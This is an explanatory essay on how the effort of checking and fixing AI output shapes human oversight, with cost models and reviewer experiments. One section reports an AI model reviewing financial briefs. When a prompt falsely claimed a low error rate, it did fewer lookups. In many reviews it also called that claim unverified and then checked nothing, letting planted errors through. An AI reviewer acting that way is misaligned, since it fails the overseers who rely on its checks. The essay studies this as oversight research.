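# How the cost of correcting AI output affects human oversight

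## What a reviewer of AI output does and what each step costs

Human review of AI output means that a person checks what an AI system has produced, then accepts or changes it, before anyone relies on it. Translators work this way with machine translations, programmers with generated code, and doctors with drafted notes. Some laws require human oversight, such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to high-risk AI systems (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*). How many mistakes a reviewer catches depends on skill and attention, but also on how much time and effort each mistake takes to deal with.

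Suppose a reviewer is collecting greenhouse gas figures from company reports. The screen shows a table from one report, the AI's figure of 533 for the company's 2020 Scope 3 emissions (indirect ones, such as those from business travel), and the question "Is this correct?" Accepting the figure takes one click on "Correct", even if the figure is wrong. To reject it, the reviewer has to select "Incorrect", find the right number and type it in. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) built this screen for a randomized experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, and found that people made fewer corrections when they had to type the right value.

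### The steps of a review

A reviewer has to doubt 533 before rejecting it, and a plausible three-digit number in a table of three-digit numbers raises little doubt. Noticing errors takes little effort because reviewers go by how the output looks, but for the same reason they miss errors that look plausible. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 and asked them, in an open question, whether they check AI results and why. Of the 890 who gave usable answers, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they already know. The share who work that way is probably higher, since respondents had to bring it up themselves. Kelley and colleagues warn that if every error in an output is hard to spot, nothing prompts this kind of check.

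Checking is the deliberate comparison of the output with something outside it. For the emissions figure, the reviewer reads the right row and column of the table, then the rules on what counts, which require, for example, that the value cover the whole company and be in tonnes. A reviewer will see a swapped digit as soon as they look at the table, but must understand the rules to notice that a figure covers only some of the company's factories. The checking cost is the time and thought needed to find out whether an output is wrong, before any repair. A careful reviewer spends this time and thought on every output, including those that turn out to be right.

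A thought experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows how tempting it is to skip this step. Two analysts get the same AI draft of a one-page brief, which would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One compares the draft with the source documents, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst saves 28 minutes but leaves both wrong figures in the brief, and whoever finds them later will have to deal with them. One of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed also cited speed: "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

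Next the reviewer decides what to do. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when needed, and they point out that overseers can fail at either. A reviewer who thinks an output is wrong may flag it (mark it as wrong without necessarily fixing it), fix it, send it back, override it (decide against the AI's recommendation) or accept it anyway. Some of these choices expose the reviewer to social pressure. A loan officer who rejects an AI credit recommendation may have to write a justification, hold up the customer and defend the decision to a manager, while a colleague who agrees with the system does none of this. Beck and colleagues raise the loan officer's case as an open question for research. Concern for one's standing can also encourage checking. Some of the people surveyed by Kelley and colleagues said they check because a mistake would make them look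 stupid when others read the work. Which pressure is stronger presumably depends on whether colleagues are more likely to notice the objection or the error.

After finding an error, a reviewer still has to repair it. The repair cost is the part of the correction cost that goes on fixing, redoing or re-requesting the output. *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of food diaries in which most of the correction cost was repair cost. An AI system had turned photographs of meals into records of foods, portions and nutrients, and the records contained errors that the researchers had chosen. The 30 participants were given the facts about ingredients and preparation and judged only the portions from the photographs, so they had little to detect. They needed 318 seconds and 44 clicks on average when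 they searched a food database and edited the fields by hand. When they could describe the change in words or pick it from suggestions, and let the AI rewrite the record, they needed 251 seconds and 21 clicks. Their ratings on a standard 100-point workload scale fell from 55 to 36. Everyone did the manual version first, so practice may explain part of the gain. Even so, the time and effort needed to fix the same known errors differed considerably depending on the tools.

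A repaired output may also be wrong. In *Cognitive effort and different task foci in post-editing of machine translation* (Nunes Vieira, 2017), nine people corrected machine-translated news articles while thinking aloud, and seven of them went back to the start of the text for a second read-through. Someone who hands the repair to an AI system may be worse off than these editors, who had made the changes themselves and could read the result. In *Repair as Representational Work*, Sato (2026) studied public accounts by people who built software with AI help. One was a beginner who rebuilt her project three times because she could not read the generated code well enough to see what had broken. Sato uses the term "serial collateral breakage" for cases where fixing one element damages another again and again. The handful of accounts, all written after the event, show that the problem occurs but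 not how often. A milder form occurs in the food records, where changing a food's identity also changes the available portion sizes, the weights and the nutrients, and the user has to look at all of them again.

The correction cost consists of making the repair and confirming it, plus any explanation, delay or conflict. Checking cost is separate because the reviewer incurs it before knowing whether anything needs correcting.

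### Time, editing and thought

Time alone is a poor measure of the effort that correcting AI output takes. Translation researchers recognized this early, since many translators now do post-editing, which means correcting a machine's draft. In 2001 Hans Krings proposed separating the time a correction takes, the physical editing it requires and the mental effort behind it. *Time Is Effort* (2025) describes how researchers have since applied this scheme to grammar-correction software. Time and editing are easy to record, as words per second and number of edits, but mental effort can't be measured directly. In *Eye tracking as a measure of cognitive effort for post-editing*, Moorkens lists the indirect measures: what editors say while thinking aloud, where they pause, and how their eyes move.

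The time, typing and thinking that a correction takes don't always rise and fall together. *Cognitive Demand and Cognitive Effort in Post-Editing* (Lacruz, Denkowski and Lavie, 2014) describes an editor who begins a change, then decides against it and restores the machine's wording. The editor has typed and thought, but the translation edit rate is zero because it compares only the draft with the final text. Thinking time and typing time also don't add up to the total time, because people think while they type. In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021), correcting a machine's draft took 63% less time than translating from scratch, with 59% fewer keystrokes and 63% fewer pauses. But the average pause was 12% longer, perhaps because the machine had already handled the easy decisions.

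Acceptance is the difficult case for oversight. Suppose two reviewers both click "Correct" on the emissions figure, one after reading the table and the rules, the other after reading neither. Their records of edits are identical, so a manager who measures review by the changes people make cannot tell which reviewer checked the figure.

Interface research offers a second distinction, which cuts across the first. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes two gaps between a person and a computer, both of which take mental effort to bridge. The gulf of execution lies between what the person wants and the actions the machine accepts. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the machine displays and the person's judgement of whether that is what they wanted. In a review, checking the output and confirming the repair belong to the gulf of evaluation, while typing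 the right value or searching a food database belongs to the gulf of execution. With a button that asks the AI to try again, acting takes almost no effort, but the reviewer then has another output to judge. That is worthwhile for a food record the user can read at a glance, but it probably wasn't for the beginner with the unreadable code.

### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

A reviewer can err by accepting a wrong output or by rejecting a right one. The table uses invented numbers to show one reviewer's decisions on 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong.

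| Reviewer's decision | 80 right outputs | 20 wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 76 | 8 (undercorrection) |
| Rejects or changes | 4 (overcorrection) | 12 |

Undercorrection is accepting a wrong output, and its rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts, here 8 of 20, or 40%. Overcorrection is rejecting or altering a right output, and its rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects or alters, here 4 of 80, or 5%. Beck and colleagues use the same two rates. Dividing the 8 accepted errors by all 100 outputs would give only 8%, which would hide how large a share of the errors the reviewer accepted.

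Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish undercorrection from overcorrection. The reviewer in the table handled 88 of the 100 outputs correctly. A more suspicious colleague who rejects 16 of the wrong outputs and 8 of the right ones also scores 88, with half the undercorrection and twice the overcorrection. Which of them an employer should prefer depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a needless change. Someone who accepts everything without looking still scores 80, because 80 of the outputs are right.

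The final work can still be wrong after a reviewer rejects a wrong output. If the reviewer makes mistakes in two of the twelve repairs, ten of the original twenty outputs remain wrong, although the undercorrection rate is still 40%. An escaped error is an error that remains in the work after human review.

One familiar explanation for undercorrection is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when available evidence contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not raise it. Researchers can measure the bias by having people judge a case before and after seeing the advice, then counting how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes this method and adds that the difficulty of verifying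 the output may contribute to the bias. So automation bias and cost are hard to separate in practice, but they differ in that a reviewer under automation bias gives the AI's answer too much weight, while one facing a high correction cost may be fairly sure the answer is wrong and mark it as correct anyway.

### The price of accepting

Reviewers' decisions are swayed by how much more work it takes to correct an output than to accept it. Beck and colleagues draw this reasoning from survey research, where people learn to avoid answers that bring a follow-up question or a demand for justification. When every answer takes the same work, workload gives people no reason to prefer one. If accepting the emissions figure takes two seconds and correcting it takes sixty, the reviewer saves 58 seconds by agreeing with the AI. Requiring reviewers to type the value they read in the table, whether or not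 it matches the AI's, would nearly eliminate that saving without making corrections any faster. However, it would add about 77 minutes of work for the 80 correct outputs in the table, and a reviewer in a hurry could still copy the AI's number without looking. Where possible, making corrections quicker narrows the gap without that extra work.

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that explanations from an AI system reduce over-reliance when verifying the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A reviewer has little reason to check an explanation if checking it takes as long as doing the task.

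The reviewer weighs all this against the harm an escaped error would do, but often misjudges the balance because someone else usually bears much of that harm. The reviewer's stake is the part of the harm that the reviewer personally takes into account. Correcting a wrong emissions figure takes the reviewer a minute now, while leaving it in harms an investor or a regulator next year, and the reviewer may never hear of it.

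Reviewing gets harder as the volume of output grows. A person can check a hundred figures in a day or so, but not the output of a large team of AI agents. Scalable oversight methods let people use limited effort to supervise AI work that is too large or too difficult to check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions, one from Amodei and colleagues in 2016, which emphasizes the scarcity of human oversight, and one from Bowman and colleagues in 2022, which emphasizes systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. One method is debate, in which AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments. Another is the process reward model, which scores the separate steps of a piece of reasoning. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), it is too early to rank such methods for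 agents in real use. They mainly reduce the effort of checking. If a person still makes the final decision, that person must still be willing to say that something is wrong and to accept the consequences of saying so.

If correcting errors took a lot of work, the reviewer in the table may have accepted the eight wrong outputs for one of three reasons. The reviewer may have looked less, because finding an error would only have brought more work. The reviewer may have looked, but in a hurry and ready to give the AI the benefit of the doubt, and so found fewer errors. Or the reviewer may have seen that a figure was wrong and let it pass. The table would be the same in each case, but the remedy would differ. A button that flags an error for someone else to fix would help get the errors the reviewer noticed corrected, but it would do nothing directly about those the reviewer never saw.

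## Estimating how much checking a reviewer will do

A reviewer who expects a long repair gains less from finding an error and so has less reason to look for one. The size of this effect depends on how often the AI is wrong, how hard its errors are to find, and how much a missed error matters to the reviewer. Lijo combines these quantities in a formula for the checking time that minimizes total cost. Few reviewers would do this calculation, but the formula shows when a higher repair cost should reduce checking and when it should make almost no difference.

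### How long to keep looking

Suppose that an AI draft contains an error with probability q, and that a reviewer needs k minutes on average to find an error that is there. Lijo assumes that as long as an error remains unfound, the chance of finding it in the next minute stays the same. The chance of having found it after V minutes is then

s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/k).

If k is 5, the reviewer finds half of the errors within three and a half minutes, 63% within five and 86% within ten, so each extra minute yields less than the one before. An error takes R minutes to repair once the reviewer finds it, and costs c minutes later on if it escapes. The expected total per draft is

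V + q·s(V)·R + q·(1 − s(V))·c.

The first term is the checking cost, and the other two are the expected repair and the expected harm from errors that escape.

Finding an error replaces a loss of c with a loss of R, so each find saves c − R minutes. After V minutes of looking, finds come at a rate of q·exp(−V/k)/k per minute. Checking is worth continuing as long as this rate multiplied by c − R is above one, because each minute then saves more than a minute. Setting the product equal to one and solving for V gives the best checking time:

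V* = k·ln(q/q₀), where q₀ = k/(c − R).

If q is below q₀, even the first minute saves less than it costs, and the reviewer should not check at all. If q is above q₀, the reviewer stops when the chance that the draft contains an undiscovered error has fallen to q₀. (If R is as large as c, there is nothing to gain from finding an error, and the best checking time is zero whatever q is.)

The mathematics comes from search theory, which Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, traces to Bernard Koopman and his colleagues, who worked on antisubmarine warfare for the US Navy during the Second World War. Koopman (1957) set out how best to distribute search effort, and Lijo's formula is the special case with only one place to search. Iida (1984) analysed a version closer to a reviewer's situation, in which searching costs a fixed amount per unit of time and a find brings a reward. For the reviewer,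 the reward is c − R.

### When the repair cost matters

Lijo's reviewer takes the whole harm of an escaped error into account. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, c is only the reviewer's stake, measured in minutes. The AI is wrong in 40% of drafts, and k is 5 minutes.

| Reviewer's stake | Repair cost | q₀ | Best checking time | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
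| 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 20% | 3.5 minutes | 20% |
| 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 50% | none | 40% |
| 600 minutes | 5 minutes | 0.84% | 19.3 minutes | 0.84% |
| 600 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.86% | 19.2 minutes | 0.86% |

When the repair time rises from 5 to 20 minutes, the reviewer with a stake of 30 minutes stops checking altogether, and twice as many errors escape. The reviewer with a stake of 600 minutes checks for about eight seconds less.

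Repair time matters only through the difference c − R. Fifteen extra minutes of repair reduce the value of finding an error from 25 minutes to 10 for the first reviewer, and from 595 to 580 for the second. Either reviewer has roughly an 8% chance of finding an error in the first minute of checking, so that minute is worth 2 minutes to the first reviewer when repairs are quick and 0.8 when they are slow, which is less than the minute spent. It is worth more than 46 minutes to the second reviewer in both cases. The first reviewer stops checking once a repair takes longer than 17.5 minutes (c − k/q), while the second would continue until repairs took almost ten hours.

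An error can do serious harm even when the reviewer has little stake in it. Suppose an escaped error loses the organisation 600 minutes, but the first reviewer takes only 30 of them into account. When repairs become slower, this reviewer's average time per draft falls from about four and a half minutes to zero, which looks like greater efficiency on a timesheet, but the expected harm to the organisation rises by 120 minutes.

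The formula also implies that a better AI may not reduce the number of escaped errors. If the error rate fell from 40% to 25%, the first reviewer, with quick repairs, would check for about one minute instead of three and a half, and 20% of drafts would still go out with an error. The undercorrection rate would rise from 50% to 80% because the AI would make fewer errors but the same number would escape. Making errors easier to find does reduce escapes. If the error rate stayed at 40% and k were halved to 2.5 minutes, the reviewer would still check for three and a half minutes, but only 10% of drafts would go out with an error.

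These exact results depend on some strong assumptions. Lijo allows at most one important error per draft and no false alarms, and assumes that every repair succeeds. Repairs that sometimes fail would make a find worth less, just as slower repairs do. If one repair in three left the error in place, a find would save the first reviewer 15 minutes instead of 25, and q₀ would rise from 20% to 33%. The detection curve is another simplification. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) called it fairly realistic for many military searches but saw definite drawbacks elsewhere. The curve never reaches 100%, whereas a reviewer who has compared every figure in a short table with its source has nothing left to search. When Lijo tried other curves, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of escaped errors no longer stayed constant as the AI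 improved. The comparison of c with R holds for any curve, because a find is still worth the harm it prevents minus the work it creates.

### Deciding whether to raise a suspicion

In the search model, a reviewer who finds an error is certain of it and repairs it whenever R is less than c. In practice, reviewers often only suspect an error. A simple rule illustrates what they might do then. It is a textbook comparison of expected costs and does not come from a study of reviewers.

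Suppose a reviewer thinks an output is wrong with probability p, and accepting a wrong output loses c minutes. Flagging the output takes R minutes whether or not the suspicion is right, perhaps because every flag requires a written explanation and a second look. Accepting it loses p·c minutes on average, so the reviewer should flag it only if p is greater than R/c. If c is 30 minutes, raising R from 5 to 20 minutes moves this threshold from 17% to 67%. If c is 600 minutes, the same change moves the threshold from 0.8% to 3.3%, so any serious doubt is still worth raising.

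A higher threshold removes true flags as well as false ones. Suppose a reviewer gives 20 suspicious outputs a 30% chance of being wrong and another 10 an 80% chance. If these estimates are accurate, 6 of the 20 and 8 of the 10 are wrong. When the stake is 30 minutes and a flag takes 5 minutes, the reviewer flags all 30 outputs and catches 14 errors, with 16 false flags. When a flag takes 20 minutes, the reviewer flags only the 10 most suspicious outputs and catches 8 errors, with 2 false flags.

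Six more errors get through, but the share of flags that are justified rises from 47% to 80%, so a manager who looked only at that share would think reviewing had improved. If each missed error loses the organisation 600 minutes, the six lose it 3,600 minutes, while writing 20 fewer flags saves 400.

When AI output is hard to correct, a reviewer may therefore check it less and also raise fewer of the doubts they do have.

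### When the worker can do the task by hand

Some people can avoid reviewing AI output by doing the work themselves. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much of the work to give to an AI and how much effort to put into checking the result. A worker who detects an error redoes the task from scratch, which takes as much effort as doing it by hand, and the second attempt can fail too. Workers differ in how efficiently they do the task and how reliably they spot the AI's mistakes.

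For any given amount of checking, the worker's expected payoff rises or falls at a constant rate as the AI gets more of the work, so the best choice is to give the AI all of it or none. The worker therefore does everything by hand, uses the AI without checking, or uses the AI with some checking. Two almost identical workers can make different choices.

In the paper's main example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. A success is worth 14 units more to the worker than a failure, so the extra ten percentage points from working by hand are worth 1.4 units. If two workers are both poor at spotting AI errors, one who needs 1.3 units of effort to do the task by hand will do it, while one who needs 1.5 will give it to the AI and not check the output. Their abilities hardly differ, but the failure rate is 25% with the first and 35% with the second. The employer is worse off with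 the second, because the employer has more to lose from a failure and counts only 30% of the worker's effort.

A more capable AI can lead more workers to use its output unchecked. If the AI's success rate rose to 70%, working by hand would raise it by only five percentage points, worth 0.7 units. Workers with weak checking skills whose effort cost was between 0.7 and 1.4 units would switch to unchecked AI output, and their success rate would fall from 75% to 70%. Huang and colleagues get this result without assuming that anyone is biased or mistaken about the AI.

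These jumps don't appear in Lijo's formula, in which checking rises gradually from zero once q passes q₀. They arise in Huang and colleagues' main model because the worker can choose to do the task by hand, an option that someone hired to review AI output usually doesn't have. For a worker who is already using the AI, both models give the same condition for starting to check if detection follows the exponential curve and each unit of checking costs the same. In Huang and colleagues' version, the value of a correction minus the cost of redoing the task takes the place of c − R.

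A worker can also go straight from no checking to a substantial amount if the first few minutes of checking achieve little. Huang and colleagues plot this jump in two cases, one where a small amount of checking detects almost nothing and one where getting started takes a lot of effort. The greenhouse gas figures in Beck and colleagues' experiment may be an example, since a reviewer who put in half the effort needed to learn the reporting rules might find none of the errors that depend on them.

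The two models also seem to disagree about repair, but this may be because corrections are so valuable in Huang and colleagues' example. When they let the worker reuse part of the AI's draft, redoing a task took 20% less effort, yet their map of which workers choose which way of working barely changed. In that example, an attempted correction is worth 10.5 units (14 units multiplied by a 75% chance of success), and redoing the task takes at most 5 units of effort. The reduction saves the least efficient worker one unit, which raises the net gain from a detected error from 5.5 units to 6.5. More efficient workers save even less. Repair also took little effort relative to the harm for the reviewer with a stake of 600 minutes. If a correction had been worth only 5.25 units, the same reduction would have raised the least efficient worker's net gain from 0.25 units to 1.25, five times as much.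 Their plot shows that a modest reduction in effort matters little when corrections are valuable, but not what happens when a correction is barely worth making.

### AI reviewers with stated costs

Both models assume the reviewer knows how often the AI is wrong. Real reviewers have to estimate this and may misjudge it. One possible cause, analysed in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), is that people treat the AI's answer as independent confirmation even when it rests on evidence they have already counted.

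In Lijo's model, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate works faster and lets more errors through. For example, if the reviewer with a stake of 600 minutes and a repair cost of 5 believes that 4% of drafts are wrong when 40% are, checking falls from 19 minutes to 8, and escaped errors rise from 0.84% of drafts to 8.4%. Overestimating the error rate is safer. A reviewer whose estimate is ten times too low loses nearly five times as many minutes in total, including later harm, as one whose estimate is ten times too high, provided that both still do some checking.

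Lijo tested this prediction by having an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, review briefs that each contained nine financial figures, three for each of three companies. Some briefs had one error, which Lijo had planted, and the rest had none. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so a full check took nine lookups. The prompt set the time for a lookup at 3 minutes and the time lost to a missed error at 600 minutes. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and was worth doing if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error.

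When the prompt gave the true error rate, the AI reviewer checked more as the rate went up, but in 96% of 120 reviews it made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it made no lookups in about three quarters of reviews. At 5%, where checking everything and checking nothing cost almost the same, it made all nine in 54% of reviews, and at 10% and above it made all nine in every review.

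Partial checking would have had some value. When Lijo limited the number of lookups, one lookup caught 32% of the planted errors and three caught 48%. But the AI reviewer seems to have considered only checking everything or checking nothing. At the 2% error rate, every review with one lookup or none contained a written comparison of the costs. Ignoring partial checking made little difference here. Lijo estimates the loss at less than one minute per draft at a 2% error rate and about four minutes at 5%.

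False reassurance had a much larger effect. Lijo had the AI review 40 draft briefs with a true error rate of 30% under different prompts. When the prompt gave the true rate, no errors got through. When it gave a rate of 3%, the AI made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the time values in the prompt, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of harm. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified only reduced the share of briefs with a wrong figure to 17.5%. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this instruction, the AI described the 3% rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

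According to the lookup logs, the AI reviewer corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. All 16 errors that escaped in this part of the experiment came from reviews that never looked up such a line. So the false reassurance made the reviewer check less, but did not make it more willing to accept an error it had seen.

This is good evidence about one AI model following explicit prices, which matters to companies that use one model to check another. It isn't direct evidence about people, who aren't given explicit prices and who get tired, guess and worry about their colleagues. Lijo varied the stated error rate but not the repair cost, and the 4.5% break-even point treats repair as free, so the experiment cannot show whether expensive repairs would have reduced checking.

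### People checking an AI's route through a maze

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence that people respond to how much effort checking takes and how much is at stake. In five experiments with a total of 731 online participants, people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI, normally right 80% of the time, suggested an exit. The researchers measured the undercorrection rate.

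When participants saw only the suggested exit, they accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, which were easy to solve unaided. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. If the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so they could check it by following the line. In the largest mazes, participants who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The route made no clear difference in the small and medium mazes, probably because the small ones were easy to solve without it and the medium ones were not hard enough for it to save much work.

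Other participants got the same route as a long written list, such as "left, left, up, right". They accepted more wrong suggestions than those who saw the line, and about as many as those who had no explanation. The list contained the same information, but checking it meant tracing every step through the maze. In a small exploratory test, the researchers coloured the route blue after the point where it crossed a wall, which made the mistake obvious. None of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

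In one experiment, 114 people each solved some large mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher, as the search model predicts. In the last experiment, participants could give up part of their reward for an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for the drawn route, which was easier to check, than for the written one.

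*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a later review of how people treat false statements from AI advisers, similarly concludes that features that make an answer easier to verify affect scrutiny more reliably than other features do. A cited source makes checking easier, while an explanation may only make the answer feel complete. This is consistent with the written routes in the mazes, which explained the AI's answer but didn't save participants much work.

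The review also points out that most studies measure whether people rely on the AI, but not the checking itself. That applies to the maze experiments too. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers, which suggests that they checked more, but the researchers did not report how long they spent checking. The tasks also had low stakes, and the AI's explanations always showed its mistakes accurately, which real explanations often don't. Vasconcelos and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to professionals making serious decisions.

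The mazes have a more basic limitation for studying how the effort of correcting AI output affects oversight. A participant who saw the AI's route go through a wall could reject the suggestion by clicking any of the other three exits. Unlike in Beck and colleagues' experiment, rejecting a wrong suggestion took no work, even though finding the right exit did.

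## Deciding whether the person who finds an error must also fix it

For their experiment with emissions figures, Beck and colleagues recruited 2,784 US residents through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave each of them ten tables. Every table came with a value "according to the AI". The researchers had chosen these values themselves to control which ones were wrong and how. Participants marked each value as correct or incorrect, and half of them also had to type the right value whenever they chose "Incorrect".

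The experiment varied two other things, which made eight groups. The first three tables had either three right values or three wrong ones, to test whether an early impression of the AI would last. Half the participants learned beforehand that the most accurate 10% would get a bonus of 75 pence on top of the £1.95 that everyone earned. The scores cover only the last seven tables, in which everyone saw four wrong values and three right ones.

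### Fewer true and false alarms

Participants who had to type the right value accepted more of the wrong values but also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66% (p = 0.028). In a regression that adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent, the difference in accuracy disappeared, but these participants still made fewer corrections. In the abstract of the journal version, published in April 2026, Beck and colleagues mention the additional accepted errors but not the reduction in needless corrections.

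*Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation that contains an earlier version of the study, gives the full regression results, which allow an estimate of how large these changes were. The regression's baseline group is Asian American women under 35 who were relatively sceptical of AI and worked fast. For them, averaged over the other conditions, the coefficients imply that having to type raised undercorrection from about 30% to 35% and lowered overcorrection from 39% to 31%. The drop in overcorrection is more certain than the rise in undercorrection, which was small enough to be due to chance among participants with no bonus and no early errors.

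The regression may understate the gain in accuracy because it adjusts for time spent on the task. Participants who had to type took longer, and the fastest quarter of participants were the least accurate, so the adjustment could remove part of the requirement's effect. But some of the extra time presumably went on typing, which doesn't improve accuracy. Either way, the difference is only about two percentage points.

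Accuracy stayed almost the same because the two changes offset each other. This would happen if people became less willing to flag values but no worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgements, measures that ability separately from willingness to flag. On its usual scale, where zero means guessing, the estimated rates for the baseline group give an ability of 0.80 without typing and 0.87 with it. This fits the R/c rule, under which reviewers need a stronger suspicion before flagging when the repair takes longer.

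Reluctance may not be the only reason the requirement reduced false alarms. Someone who rejects 533 and then has to supply the right value will probably go back to the table, and may find 533 there. Beck and colleagues don't report how often participants clicked "Incorrect" and then changed their minds, so it's hard to say how much of the reduction came from reluctance and how much from rechecking.

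Whether fewer flags are harmful depends partly on how common errors are. In the experiment, four of every seven values were wrong. With that share of errors and the estimated rates, requiring people to fix the errors they find does more harm than good if a missed error is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a needless correction. If only 10% of values were wrong, there would be many more correct values to protect, so a missed error would have to be more than about 14 times as bad for the requirement to do more harm than good. That could easily be true of a wrong drug dose, but probably not of a clumsy phrase in an internal memo.

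### Larger influences than typing

The kind of error mattered far more than the typing requirement. Participants caught 82% of values with a slip such as two swapped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31% of those that broke the definition rules. In another table, from BlackBerry's report, the AI's value was right, but seeing this required knowing the difference between two methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted it, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Dropping the typing requirement would do little in cases like these, for which Beck recommends expert review.

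A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with a more favourable view accepted more wrong values. For the baseline group, which had no bonus or early errors, the regression implies an undercorrection rate of 39% among people at or above the median attitude score, against 32% among the sceptics below it. Sceptics also rejected more correct values, but they were more accurate overall. According to the journal abstract, attitudes were the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. The dissertation's regression doesn't clearly support that, since time spent and some of the demographic differences have larger coefficients. Attitudes also weren't randomly assigned, so something else about the sceptics may explain their better results.

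The bonus had no overall effect. One participant in ten received 75 pence, so it was worth an average of 7.5 pence for the whole task, whereas the maze experiment that found an effect paid up to 50 cents for each correct answer. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small, or that participants were already doing their best on a hard task. In the dissertation's analysis, people who had both the bonus and the typing requirement made even fewer corrections than the separate effects would predict. Beck finds this hard to interpret, and in the later preprint, including such combinations in the analysis made no meaningful difference to the main results.

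Three wrong values at the start didn't change how people treated the next seven tables either. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who expects more errors should check more. Participants may already have had firm beliefs about AI, or they may have judged each table on its own. Either way, it would be unwise to assume that reviewers will become more careful after the AI makes several errors.

All these results come from crowdworkers, who spent about nine minutes on the tables and had no stake in the emissions figures beyond their pay. The experiment may understate the effect in a long working day, because a minor nuisance in the first ten tables could become a strong reason to click "Correct" by the two-hundredth. Experts might also react differently. Nobody did the task without AI suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether participants would have made fewer mistakes unaided.

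### When correcting takes no more work than accepting

Effort is only one reason people leave errors in place. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), keeping a wrong score took as much work as changing it, because every teacher entered a grade either way. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw one piece of student work with a score of 5 out of 10. The fair score was either 2 or 8, and the teacher could work it out from a checklist that marked each of the student's five answers as right or wrong. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and half that an AI system had.

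If every teacher had kept the 5, the final grades would have been three points off. When the 5 was too harsh, the final grades were off by about 1.4 points on average if it was labeled as a colleague's and 1.6 if it was labeled as an AI's. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too generous, the final grades were off by almost two points under either label, with no clear difference between them.

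The AI label mattered only for harsh scores, and it accounts for a small part of the total error. Teachers left nearly half of a colleague's harsh mistake in place even with the checklist in front of them. Some may not have considered it a mistake. Several commented that grades should reflect illness, learning difficulties or a child's situation at home, and a teacher who thinks that way may have reasons not to give the score the checklist implies.

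Megalokonomou, quoted in Monash Business School's article about the study, *AI blind spot*, attributes the asymmetry to how people see a strict AI: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after entering their own grade, and they rated the AI below the human colleague in both versions, although the difference was smaller for harsh scores. Goulas and colleagues call their analysis of the reasons suggestive.

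The AI label had a clear effect among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who considered themselves good with technology, but not among older teachers, those with only a first degree or those less confident with technology. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so the comparison is uncertain, but it points in the same direction as the emissions experiment, in which people who liked AI missed more of its errors.

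If reviewers of the emissions figures had to type a value every time, accepting a figure would take as much work as correcting it, but that wouldn't change how far they trust the source. These teachers were in the same position, and their grades were still well off the fair score on average.

### Giving the repair to someone else

Beck and colleagues instead propose having one group of people judge whether the values the AI produced are right and a second group correct those the first flagged. Judges would then do the same amount of work whether or not they flagged a value. An earlier experiment, also covered in Beck's dissertation, offers some precedent for separating the questions. People labelled statements for hate speech differently depending on whether the questions appeared on one screen or two.

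The emissions experiment tested only half of this proposal. Participants who didn't have to type were in much the same position as the judges would be, and they caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. But nobody then dealt with their flags. A second person has to find the problem again before fixing it, and look into the false alarms too.

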